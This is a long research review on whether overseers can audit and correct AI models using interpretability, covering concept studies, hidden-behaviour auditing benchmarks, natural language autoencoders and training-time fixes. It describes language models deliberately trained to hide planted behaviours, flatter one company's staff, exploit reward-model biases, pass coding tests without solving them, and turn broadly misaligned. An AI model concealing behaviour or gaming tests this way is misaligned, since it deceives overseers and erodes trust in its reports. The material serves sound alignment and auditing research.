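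These calculations assume that every change was final and switched a concept to the opposite value. But people could undo a change by clicking again, and the instructions encouraged them to explore. If they often switched a correct concept to see what would happen and then switched it back, the true break-even points are lower than 13% and 29%.

The bird concepts were probably also easier to judge than the email concepts. When two of the researchers independently labelled the concepts in the study items, they agreed on 90% of the labels for birds but only 74% for emails. People can see whether a bird's chest is striped, but they may reasonably disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone". Asking people about concepts is much less useful when they find the concepts as hard to judge as the label itself.

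Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) note in *When Lower Harm Misleads* that correcting only some of a model's wrong concepts can leave its prediction worse than correcting none. Suppose the bird model wrongly detects a crest, which suggests a Savannah sparrow, and a warm-coloured chest, which suggests a Le Conte's sparrow. If the two errors cancel out, removing only the crest could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

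One response is to train models so that corrections do less harm. Lai and colleagues examined this approach on breast ultrasound images, using true concept values as the corrections. They separated the harm H, which is the average increase in loss from corrections that made a prediction worse, from the useful gain G, which is the average decrease from corrections that made it better:

loss after correction = loss before correction + H − G

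Training a model on the worst correction for each image, rather than the average correction, reduced the harm but reduced the useful gain by more. This happened in all 21 comparisons when both models started from the same uncorrected prediction. A model whose predictions never changed when corrected would show no harm, so low harm is not evidence that people can correct a model effectively.

### Blackjack players and skin specialists

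Two earlier studies with human users also found no significant benefit from changing concepts, though both were small. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 104 people, mostly university staff and students, to play blackjack. Each person played one game alone and 14 with a model that suggested moves. Half used a model that chose the recommended move 98.9% of the time, and half used one deliberately weakened to 81.3%.

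Blackjack lets people judge the parts of a decision even if they can't judge the whole. The concepts described the cards, such as the player's total and the dealer's first card. Anyone can check these by looking at the table, but choosing the best move requires knowledge of strategy. Each half had four groups of 13 people. One group saw only suggested moves, another also saw the concepts, a third could change the concepts with sliders, and a fourth had sliders and heat maps showing which parts of the image had influenced the model.

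People who saw the concepts chose better moves than people who saw only the suggestions (p = 0.042). Only 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them. Those 23 did not do significantly better than the groups without sliders (p = 0.27) or than people who had sliders but did not use them (p = 0.195).

Given the break-even calculation, one possible reason is that the stronger model got 99.8% of the concepts right, which left almost nothing to fix. The weakened model got 96.4% right. In the groups with sliders but no heat maps, people who changed concepts did better than those who didn't when using the weakened model (84.3% against 75.7%) and slightly worse when using the stronger one (83.8% against 86.6%). This pattern is expected, but each comparison divides only 13 people by whether they chose to change concepts, so it is very weak evidence.

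Furby and colleagues also tested 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology. The participants decided whether each of ten images showed a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. The model was right on 70% of the images. All 12 could change the model's concepts, and half also had heat maps. The seven who made changes scored 78.6%, and the five who didn't scored 78.0%.

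The participants as a group did better than the model, but nobody diagnosed the images without the model. The specialists might have scored just as well on their own. The study also had no group that saw only the model's label, so it cannot measure what the concepts added.

In most of the groups, the changes made the concepts more accurate but not the model's answers. Among the specialists, only 14 of the 93 changes altered the model's diagnosis. Furby and colleagues infer that the models and the participants relied on different concepts. That is plausible, though with so few changes the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Bogani and colleagues also note that sliders are confusing for yes-or-no concepts. It isn't clear, for example, what a player would mean by setting "the dealer has a ten" to 0.6.

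### Correctors who make mistakes

The robot experiment in the previous section showed that it matters which concepts a corrector gets wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues calculated that the simulated expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the similarly accurate language model's achieved only 11%. When they swapped only the two sets of answers about whether the robots had knees, the gains swapped too.

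This suggests asking people only about the concepts they judge better than the model does. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained models to do this. For each concept, the model either gives its own value or defers to a person. The objective charges 1 for a wrong value from the model. Deferring costs a fixed amount λ, plus 1 if the person is wrong. The model should therefore defer when

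P(person is right) − λ > P(model is right)

For example, if the person is right about a concept 80% of the time and the model 70% of the time, the model should defer when λ is 0.05 but not when it is 0.15.

In one example, the model deferred to a person on five of the 112 concepts for a photo of a sparrow, and the person's answers changed its prediction from the wrong species to the right one. Across the whole bird dataset, however, deferring on concepts gave no advantage. Pugnana and colleagues simulated the human answers from the uncertainty that the original annotators recorded, and these answers were too unreliable to help. Training such a model also requires the true concepts and the person's answers for many earlier cases. An overseer can use it without knowing the answer to the current case, but only if somebody has already measured how reliable the overseer is on similar cases.

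People often know they might be wrong, but most interfaces give them no way to express this. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) asked 89 people to describe birds using probabilities. Someone might give a 70% chance that a beak was dagger-shaped and 30% that it was pointed. Each person judged 28 groups of concepts for each of two photos, giving 4,984 answers in total.

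Models trained on definite labels coped poorly with these uncertain corrections. Some corrections changed a wrong prediction to a right one, and others did the reverse. Training on uncertain labels helped but did not solve the problem. People also tended to underestimate small probabilities and overestimate large ones. Sometimes nobody could have known the answer, for example when a bird's tail was out of sight. Bogani and colleagues avoided this by using only photos where all the relevant parts were visible, so their bird study was an easier test than many real tasks.

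Errors in the training data make a model harder to correct too. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained bird classifiers after randomly reversing some of the concept labels. They then deliberately supplied wrong corrections. A model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy from a few of these, but models trained on noisy labels lost much more. Even when the researchers set every concept to its true value, a model trained with 40% of its labels reversed reached only 53.1% accuracy, compared with 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels. The clean model scored 74.3% with no corrections at all.

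Park and colleagues recommend correcting the concepts about which the model is least certain. An overseer can find these without any ground truth for the case, because they are the ones whose predicted probabilities are closest to 0.5. In their tests, though, the corrections were always true. Collins and colleagues point out that concepts that are hard for a model may also be hard for people, which would make them poor ones to ask about. The robots' knees were an example, since neither the concept bottleneck model nor the language model could detect them better than chance.

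## Can looking inside reveal a fault nobody told the overseer to look for?

Looking inside a model sometimes reveals a fault that nobody told the overseer to look for, but it has worked much better for checking an existing suspicion. Participants in the bird and email studies had a list of six concepts to check, which an overseer who receives a new model does not have. For example, somebody has to notice that an X-ray classifier relies on chest drains before anyone can correct it.

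Finding a fault means coming up with a suspicion, such as that the classifier relies on drains, while confirming it means testing that suspicion. The two are easy to confuse, because a heat map that highlights a drain looks like a discovery even if the researcher chose that X-ray because it showed a drain.

### Tags, stripes and blurs

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested the two tasks separately in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays. They ask whether an explanation of the model's predictions would reveal this reliance.

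The researchers built models with this kind of fault by adding a spurious cue (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a model faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They then tried heat maps and two other kinds of explanation. Concept activation measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined. Training-point ranking lists the training images that most influenced the prediction. Three measures describe how well each one works:

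| Measure | Explanations it compares | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The faulty model's, for images with the cue, against a perfect one that marks only the cue | The method can confirm the cue |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and sound models', for images without the cue | Nothing would alert the user |
| False alarm | The faulty and sound models', for images with the cue | A sound model looks faulty |

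For tags on hand X-rays, four heat-map methods had known-signal scores of 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical images, so they could confirm a tag fairly well. But their false-alarm scores were 0.51 to 0.68, because the maps often highlighted the tag even when the model did not use it. Blur was hard to detect with heat maps or concept activation, even for someone who knew to look for it.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, so the faulty model's maps looked different from the sound model's. That would not help the engineer much, since she has no second model to compare hers with. The fourth method, Guided Backprop, was the best at confirming the tag, but it scored 0.75, so it was the least likely to alert anyone who didn't know about the tag.

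In the second part of the study, 200 people rated how willing they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
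|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who were not warned did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any method, and those who were warned conclusively rejected them only with concept activation.

The explanations helped unwarned people somewhat: they rated the faulty model 3 with any explanation and 4 without one. With training images, they also rated the sound model lower. With concept activation, the gap between the sound and faulty models was one point with or without a warning, so the warning seems to have made people more suspicious of both, though medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. An engineer couldn't learn from a rating of 3 what is wrong with the model, so she still couldn't correct it.

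### Information that people cannot read

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations do contain information about unknown cues. They tested this by replacing the human user with a trained classifier. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound image models. They used explanations from 70 of each to train the classifier to tell faulty models from sound ones, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

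On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time using heat maps and 80% to 89% using influential training images. Guessing would give 50%. The classifier could sometimes detect the fault from pictures without the cue, even in classes that had never appeared with the cue. When the cue was a small square, its accuracy on these pictures was 59% with heat maps and 86% with influential training images.

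The reply also shows a weakness in the cause-for-concern measure. For the square, faulty and sound models' explanations of training images scored 0.991, which means nearly identical, but the classifier could usually tell them apart. In a toy test, ideal heat maps and heat maps of pure noise both scored above 0.99.

Still, the classifier was trained on explanations from 140 models, each labelled sound or faulty, and the faulty ones all had the same cue as the models in the test. This is the second state of knowledge from the first section, in which the overseer knows the answers to other cases. An engineer who opens one model's heat maps for the first time doesn't know what a faulty model's maps usually look like. The classifier also doesn't identify the cue. And since the researchers trained a separate set of models for each cue, the scores don't show whether a classifier trained on squares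 would detect a stripe.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers or becoming defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained all the models not to admit to their behaviour, using a stronger method for half of each group.

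The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. Nobody told it which behaviour to look for. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if another AI model judged any of them right. This standard is generous because an overseer with ten guesses would still have to work out which one to act on.

The most successful tools did not look inside the model. In text completion, the model continues raw text instead of answering in a chat. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. The "scaffolded" versions use a helper model to write many varied inputs, run them all and return the results.

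| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolding helped because the investigator used the plain versions badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried it. With prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. Many of the behaviours appear only in particular circumstances, so varied inputs are more likely to trigger them. When the model that favours Anthropic's researchers had to write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to compare how the model treated people from different companies. The investigator found the behaviour in 15 of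 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the internal tools helped.

Text completion also did better because of how the researchers had planted the faults. On models trained with documents, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs after the milder concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger kind. Since the four groups of models were equal in size, its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on models trained with conversations. The overseer of a real model doesn't know how the model's faults arose, so can't count on the higher rates.

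The five internal tools helped mainly on models trained on documents with the milder concealment method, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment method, they changed the rate by about one point. After the stronger concealment training, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 points worse with the tools than with chat alone. Steering towards honesty was the most harmful, because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not committed and so gave the investigator false leads.

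In one group of models with a bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in 8 of 16 runs with SAE features, up from 1 without them. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy. Two of the scaffolded tools found it in 15 runs. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The SAE returned a feature for competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check a hypothesis against the evidence but hard to generate the right one.

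### When asking is enough

An internal tool can add little if a model describes its own fault when sampled in the right way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often models with planted biases described those biases and how often an auditor without internal access found them.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, separated the two sources of information. They also proved a limit on what an internal reading can add to an overseer's accuracy in predicting a model's decisions:

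gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here X is a new case, Y is the model's decision on it, W is the internal reading, D is the record of earlier decisions, and V is the model's own explanation. I is the mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X reveal. If the explanation reveals the whole rule, I is zero and the internal reading adds nothing. The limit applies to the best possible reader of W, and a real overseer may gain much less, as the engineer with her heat maps would.

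To test this, the researchers trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation and some described a false rule. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others. When the model could explain its rule correctly, asking it to do so worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanation was missing or false, tools based on gradients, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the decision, improved the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. SAEs and two other kinds of internal tool gave no reliable benefit. Their readings mostly reflected what was in the input, such as a car's colour, whether or not the rule used it.

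These gains are small, but they occur in the situation that worries overseers most, where the model's account of itself is missing or misleading.

### Descriptions of activations in plain language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written description of a model's activations, so the overseer does not have to choose a concept or ask a question first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation h into a few short passages of text. The second, R, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training adjusts both to minimise the average error:

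E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore first train both copies on ordinary summaries, which keeps the later descriptions in normal English. The final reconstructions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The main test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Researchers had trained it on documents about an invented study of biases in reward models, which score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered this common cause of the habits. In earlier work, auditors had needed access to the training data to succeed. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors without that access succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an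 NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

This is probably the best evidence so far that looking inside a model can find a fault nobody described to the auditor. The NLA's descriptions sometimes described a habit as a known bias of reward models, or even named the invented study, although the NLA's training data did not include the documents about that study. The NLA started from a copy of the faulty model, which had learned those documents, but an overseer could also start from a copy of a real model.

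Even so, at least 85% of the audits failed. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found, and an NLA trained on a later layer never revealed the common cause. If the overseer ran ten independent audits, each with a 13% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 75% of the time, but the overseer would then have to pick the right report out of ten. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier auditor that used training data as well as internal tools. It succeeded 13% of the time on the same game, and pooling the findings of many runs raised this to 42%.

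NLA descriptions also sometimes mention phrases that were never in the text. Those errors are easy to check, but false claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at several points in a text were more likely to be true. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so producing one for every token is impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

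Another objection is that an NLA might be inferring its explanation from the nearby text, which it can partly reconstruct from the activation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. NLAs built for the original models produced the word at 14% to 27% of positions. They can't have copied it from the models' replies, though the hints may have made it guessable.

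In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims a natural language autoencoder (NLA) made by briefly rewarding true ones at the end of training. But none of their changes made the NLA better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which an overseer would want to know.

### Faults that nobody planted

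Planted faults may be unusually easy to detect by looking inside the model. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, instead studied odd behaviour that arose by itself in ordinary use. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

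The researchers collected many such experiments and asked another AI model to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations). None of the tools improved the predictions. On Gemma, the changes in AUROC ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every interval included zero. They excluded steering because intervening on the model would have come close to running the experiment itself.

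Their explanation is that a planted fault often shows up as content unrelated to the prompt. If an internal reading mentions reward models while the user is asking for an omelette recipe, the auditor has something to investigate. The cause of a natural fault is usually in the prompt itself, like the word "max", so a reading that mentions it doesn't look suspicious. The NLA's output stated the causal link in 0.6% of the cases where an edit did change the behaviour.

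Karvonen and colleagues also disagree with Sheshadri and colleagues about which part of the job is hard. They think a leading AI model can usually find the cause of an odd behaviour within 10 to 100 guesses, so the hard part is picking the right guess. One of their examples is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA descriptions had led Anthropic's researchers to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the question into English but not the answer. Given only a description of the behaviour, the older Claude Opus 4.5 named this cause in its first three guesses in 6 of 10 attempts.

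Both groups could be right, because Anthropic's researchers were trying to explain the Russian replies they had already seen, while AuditBench's investigator first had to find a behaviour without knowing what it was.

Every model in AuditBench had a planted fault, so the benchmark can't show how often an investigator would report a fault in a sound model. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predicted stroke outcomes, and mixed these with eight unaltered models. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits and almost always listed it first. It also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of the unaltered models. In 11 of those 21, a later check could not find the first listed problem in the model. The instructions had named the three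 kinds of flaw to look for, so even this test partly measured the ability to confirm a suspected fault.

People can recognise nearly all of these planted faults once somebody names them. They don't need to know the right answer to see that a model shouldn't flatter one company's staff, or that a hospital tag isn't a sign of arthritis. But in Liu and Yang's study, the auditor also listed 601 relationships from the unaltered models that it did not expect from medical knowledge, and any of them could have been an error or a real discovery. Only 11% held up in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. The auditor's estimates of which would hold up were a weak guide, with an AUROC of 0.66, and testing them required the recorded outcomes of 7,578 patients.

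## Can an overseer remove a bad reason without knowing the right output?

In simple cases, an overseer can remove a bad reason without knowing the right output. An overseer who understands the task can look for features inside the model that are irrelevant to the task and remove them. In several experiments, this improved the model on cases for which the overseer had no answers. However, most of these experiments used cues that anyone would recognise as irrelevant, such as a nurse's gender.

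### Two classifiers that agree on every available case

In the X-ray training set from the first section, a classifier that detects collapsed lungs and one that detects chest drains would agree on every scan, so no test on those scans could tell them apart. More scans of the same kind wouldn't help.

Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, has stated this problem precisely. Two classifiers, C₁ and C₂, are behaviourally identical on a set of cases A, meaning they give the same output for every case in A. Outside A they sometimes disagree, and one is more accurate. The overseer has the cases in A and a description of the task in words, and must work out which classifier is more accurate.

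In the strict version, the overseer sees no cases from outside A. In the relaxed version, they see such cases but not the right answers. In the X-ray example, they would see scans with a drain but no collapse, without being told the diagnosis. Both versions allow unlabelled data from elsewhere, such as the general text a language model was trained on.

One of Marks's examples is a classifier that reports whether a diamond is still in a vault. As long as nobody tampers with the camera, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" are true in the same cases, so the classifier's answers don't reveal which it is tracking. But an overseer might notice that the answers always depend on features about cameras. Marks thinks this kind of case is promising because the suspicious feature is easy to recognise, but expects the method to fail when the overseer has to tell "true" from "true according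 to humans".

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) addressed a small instance of this problem with a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They used short biographies of male professors and female nurses to train a classifier to tell the professions apart from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Gender and profession matched in every biography, so the classifier could fit the labels equally well using either one.

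They then tested it on an equal mix of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9% of the time. SHIFT corrects such a classifier in four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the original biographies.
2. Inspect the most influential features and judge whether each is relevant to the task.
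3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If needed, retrain the classifier on the original biographies with those features still switched off.

The first step measures how the classifier's loss m = −log C(y | x) changes when a feature's activation a becomes zero:

effect of feature = m(x with a = 0) − m(x)

A positive effect means the feature helped the classifier reach the right label. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients. The simplest estimate is −a · ∂m/∂a, but they used a more accurate version that averages the gradient over ten points between zero and a.

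This left 67 influential features. For each one, the researchers read the passages of general text that activated it most and looked at which words it made the model more likely to write. One feature responded to female names. Another had no clear pattern of activation but promoted words such as "himself", "beard" and "bald". The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features to be irrelevant and removed them.

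| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data, though its accuracy on the worst group was slightly lower. Choosing features by the researchers' judgement worked at least as well as an oracle method that used the balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for predicting gender. SAE features were essential, because when the researchers tried SHIFT with individual neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

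It is less clear how much SHIFT improves on simpler methods that use the same knowledge. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a biography by how closely its activations match a list of concepts, achieved over two thirds of the final gain without an SAE. Someone who knows that gender is irrelevant could also delete names and pronouns from the biographies before training, but the comparison doesn't include this. One advantage of SHIFT is that nobody has to suspect gender in advance, although anyone who looked through this training set would probably notice that all the nurses were women.

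As with the chest drains, removing a bad reason can also make a classifier less accurate overall. The results in the table imply that the original classifier correctly classified 99% of the people who fitted the pattern (male professors and female nurses) and 24% of those who didn't. After SHIFT and retraining, these figures were 95% and 91%. SHIFT would therefore lower overall accuracy in any population where fewer than about 6% of people break the pattern. An overseer might still prefer the corrected classifier because it is fairer, but would need to know roughly how many people break the pattern to predict whether it will make fewer mistakes.

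One critic questioned whether SHIFT had solved the strict version of the problem, because the general text that the researchers used to train the SAEs and interpret their features presumably mentioned some female professors and male nurses, who separate the two cues. Marks replied that the features would have been about as easy to interpret from the original biographies alone, since a feature that responds to female pronouns would still stand out. Such a feature might in theory respond only to pronouns that refer to nurses, but that would be a strange feature for a model to have.

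Marks accepted that such possibilities could be harder to rule out in larger models with subtler faults. The reply is convincing for gender, but it is a prediction rather than a result.

### Repeating SHIFT without the human judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, applied SHIFT to Pythia-70M and a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, using both biographies and product reviews. They replaced the human judge with a language model that rated how strongly each feature related to each concept. They scored the results by the share of the possible improvement that the correction achieved:

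score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this measure, the original SHIFT experiment scored 0.86 before retraining. In the new experiments, removing features improved the biased classifiers in both models. The judge agreed moderately with human ratings, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It tended to miss real connections between a feature and a concept.

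The researchers also tried a quicker version, which removes the features that contribute most to a probe trained to predict gender. This needs no judge, but somebody must already have identified gender as the problem and labelled examples by gender. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for SAEs, adopted this version as its score for removing spurious correlations. A high score therefore shows that an SAE can separate gender from profession, but not that an overseer would discover the reliance on gender.

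The score proved unreliable even for comparing SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that a standard SAE for Gemma-2-2B scored 0.17 after ten features were removed and 0.35 after 500 were. With 500 features removed, the score fell as SAEs received more training, which would mean that untrained SAEs are better. With ten removed, it fell with training for two of the four SAEs in one set. On artificial data with known true features, SAEs that recovered those features better tended to score worse when many features were removed.

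In the 2024 experiments, scores rose with training on average, though those experiments removed 50 features and used the language model as a filter. Chanin's results are stronger evidence against the automated score than against SHIFT, which used a human judge and removed features from many parts of the model instead of one. But they leave the original result, which came from a very small model, with little solid support from larger models.

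### Screening job applicants without knowing whom to interview

Hiring is a more realistic test, because nobody can look up which applicants deserve an interview. An overseer can still insist that changing only the name on a CV should not change the decision. Researchers can then measure bias without knowing the right answers, by comparing how often the same CVs get an interview under different names.

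*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) applied this test to several language models. Instructions to ignore race and gender worked well in simple scenarios but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, always favouring Black over white applicants and women over men. The models' written reasoning showed no sign of this bias.

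The internal correction starts with a set of artificial examples that differ in the race or gender of the person described. As with the drain direction, the researchers took the difference of averages, here rescaled to a direction u of length one. They then found b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, and moved every activation vector v to it:

v′ = v − (u · v − b)u

Taking the dot product with u gives u · v′ = b, so every applicant has the same neutral value along the direction. The researchers set this value to the midpoint because setting it to zero left some models unable to give valid answers.

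The correction reduced the differences in interview rates to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all. It also worked when the only clue to an applicant's race was membership of a college's alumni network, which would be hard to remove from a CV without losing relevant information. On MMLU, two of the models lost less than half a percentage point, while Gemma-3 models lost 1 to 3.7 points.

Here, acting on the internals clearly worked better than putting the same knowledge into a prompt. The method requires examples labelled by race and gender, so the overseer needed more than a belief that race is irrelevant. The test shows only that names had stopped affecting the decisions. A model that picked applicants at random would also pass, so the overseer still needs other evidence that the decisions are good.

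### Blocking a concept during training

SHIFT and the hiring correction act on models that have already learned the bad reason. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which a team led by Helena Casademunt introduced in 2025, tries to stop a model from learning it. While the model trains, CAFT removes the part of its activations x that lies along an unwanted direction v of length one:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

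Since v · x′ = 0, the later layers receive no information along that direction. Training then has to reduce the loss in some other way, ideally by using the intended reason.

The team found candidate directions using SAEs and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. They used only the training data and the trained model's replies to ordinary chat prompts, so they did not need to see the model misbehave in the situations they later tested. A person then read the text that activated each direction most strongly and chose which directions to block.

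Two of the tests used multiple-choice questions in which a misleading cue predicted the right answer in every training example. In one, the model had to pick the grammatically correct pronoun, but could get every training example right by matching the pronoun to a stereotype about the person's job. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sport and grammar, and the model had to learn which one to ignore.

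The team then reversed the cue in the test questions, so a model that relied on it would get nearly everything wrong. In some of these tests, CAFT raised accuracy from almost 0% to almost 100%. It failed on one pair of topics, subject–verb agreement and pronouns, because the researchers struggled to find separate features for such similar kinds of grammar. SAEs worked better than PCA on the multiple-choice tasks.

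The third test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may start recommending self-harm to users. The aim was for the model to learn to write insecure code without behaving badly in other ways. The goal is odd, but it makes it easy to check whether a correction removes only its target.

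Some of the blocked directions responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. CAFT with PCA made a Qwen model's misaligned answers 18 times less common and a Mistral model's 6 times less common, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples did not explain the improvement, because models trained with CAFT were much less misaligned at the same level of insecure coding. Directions chosen by a person also worked better than random directions or the ones ranked highest by an automatic method, so human judgement contributed something.

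The team doesn't claim CAFT is the best solution to any of these problems, and thinks examples of good behaviour would probably work better for emergent misalignment. CAFT is meant for cases where such examples are unavailable. Blocking one bad reason doesn't ensure that the model learns the right one. The model might learn another bad reason, or represent the blocked concept along directions that CAFT didn't remove.

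### Describing the bad reason instead

An overseer who can name a bad reason may not need to find it inside the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. In one experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and capital letters. When the instruction was "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English but often kept the capitals. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

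The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three kinds of training data, one of which contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. But the instruction had to describe the problem. A similar-looking one that mentioned writing code but not errors had no benefit. The description could be vague. A warning about "an unusual token" protected models against a hidden trigger without identifying the trigger.

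A vague instruction about malice uses the same knowledge of what is relevant, but without access to the model's internals. CAFT's advantage is that it can suggest what the problem might be. But the instruction takes almost no effort to try, so it sets a demanding standard for internal methods.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared inoculation prompting with a related method that adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that training has less need to shift the model in that direction. Adding the direction was very effective at preventing emergent misalignment when models learned from examples, but it stopped them from learning tasks by trial and error with rewards. Inoculation prompting worked well on a model with 32 billion parameters and less well on one with 7 billion.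 Both methods also partly prevented models from learning the narrow behaviour that the training was supposed to teach, whereas Tan and colleagues had found that their models still learned it.

The method with the best overall results mixed in ordinary, well-behaved examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. It used neither internals nor a description. An overseer can do this only if they have examples of good behaviour and have already seen enough of the bad behaviour to train models that show it. Kaczér and colleagues did not test CAFT, so their results can't be compared directly with CAFT's.

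### Choosing what preference data should teach

Companies often train language models on pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one response to the other. The preferred responses may differ from the others in ways that nobody meant to reward, such as using more emojis. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to find these differences before training, so that a person could decide which ones the model should learn.

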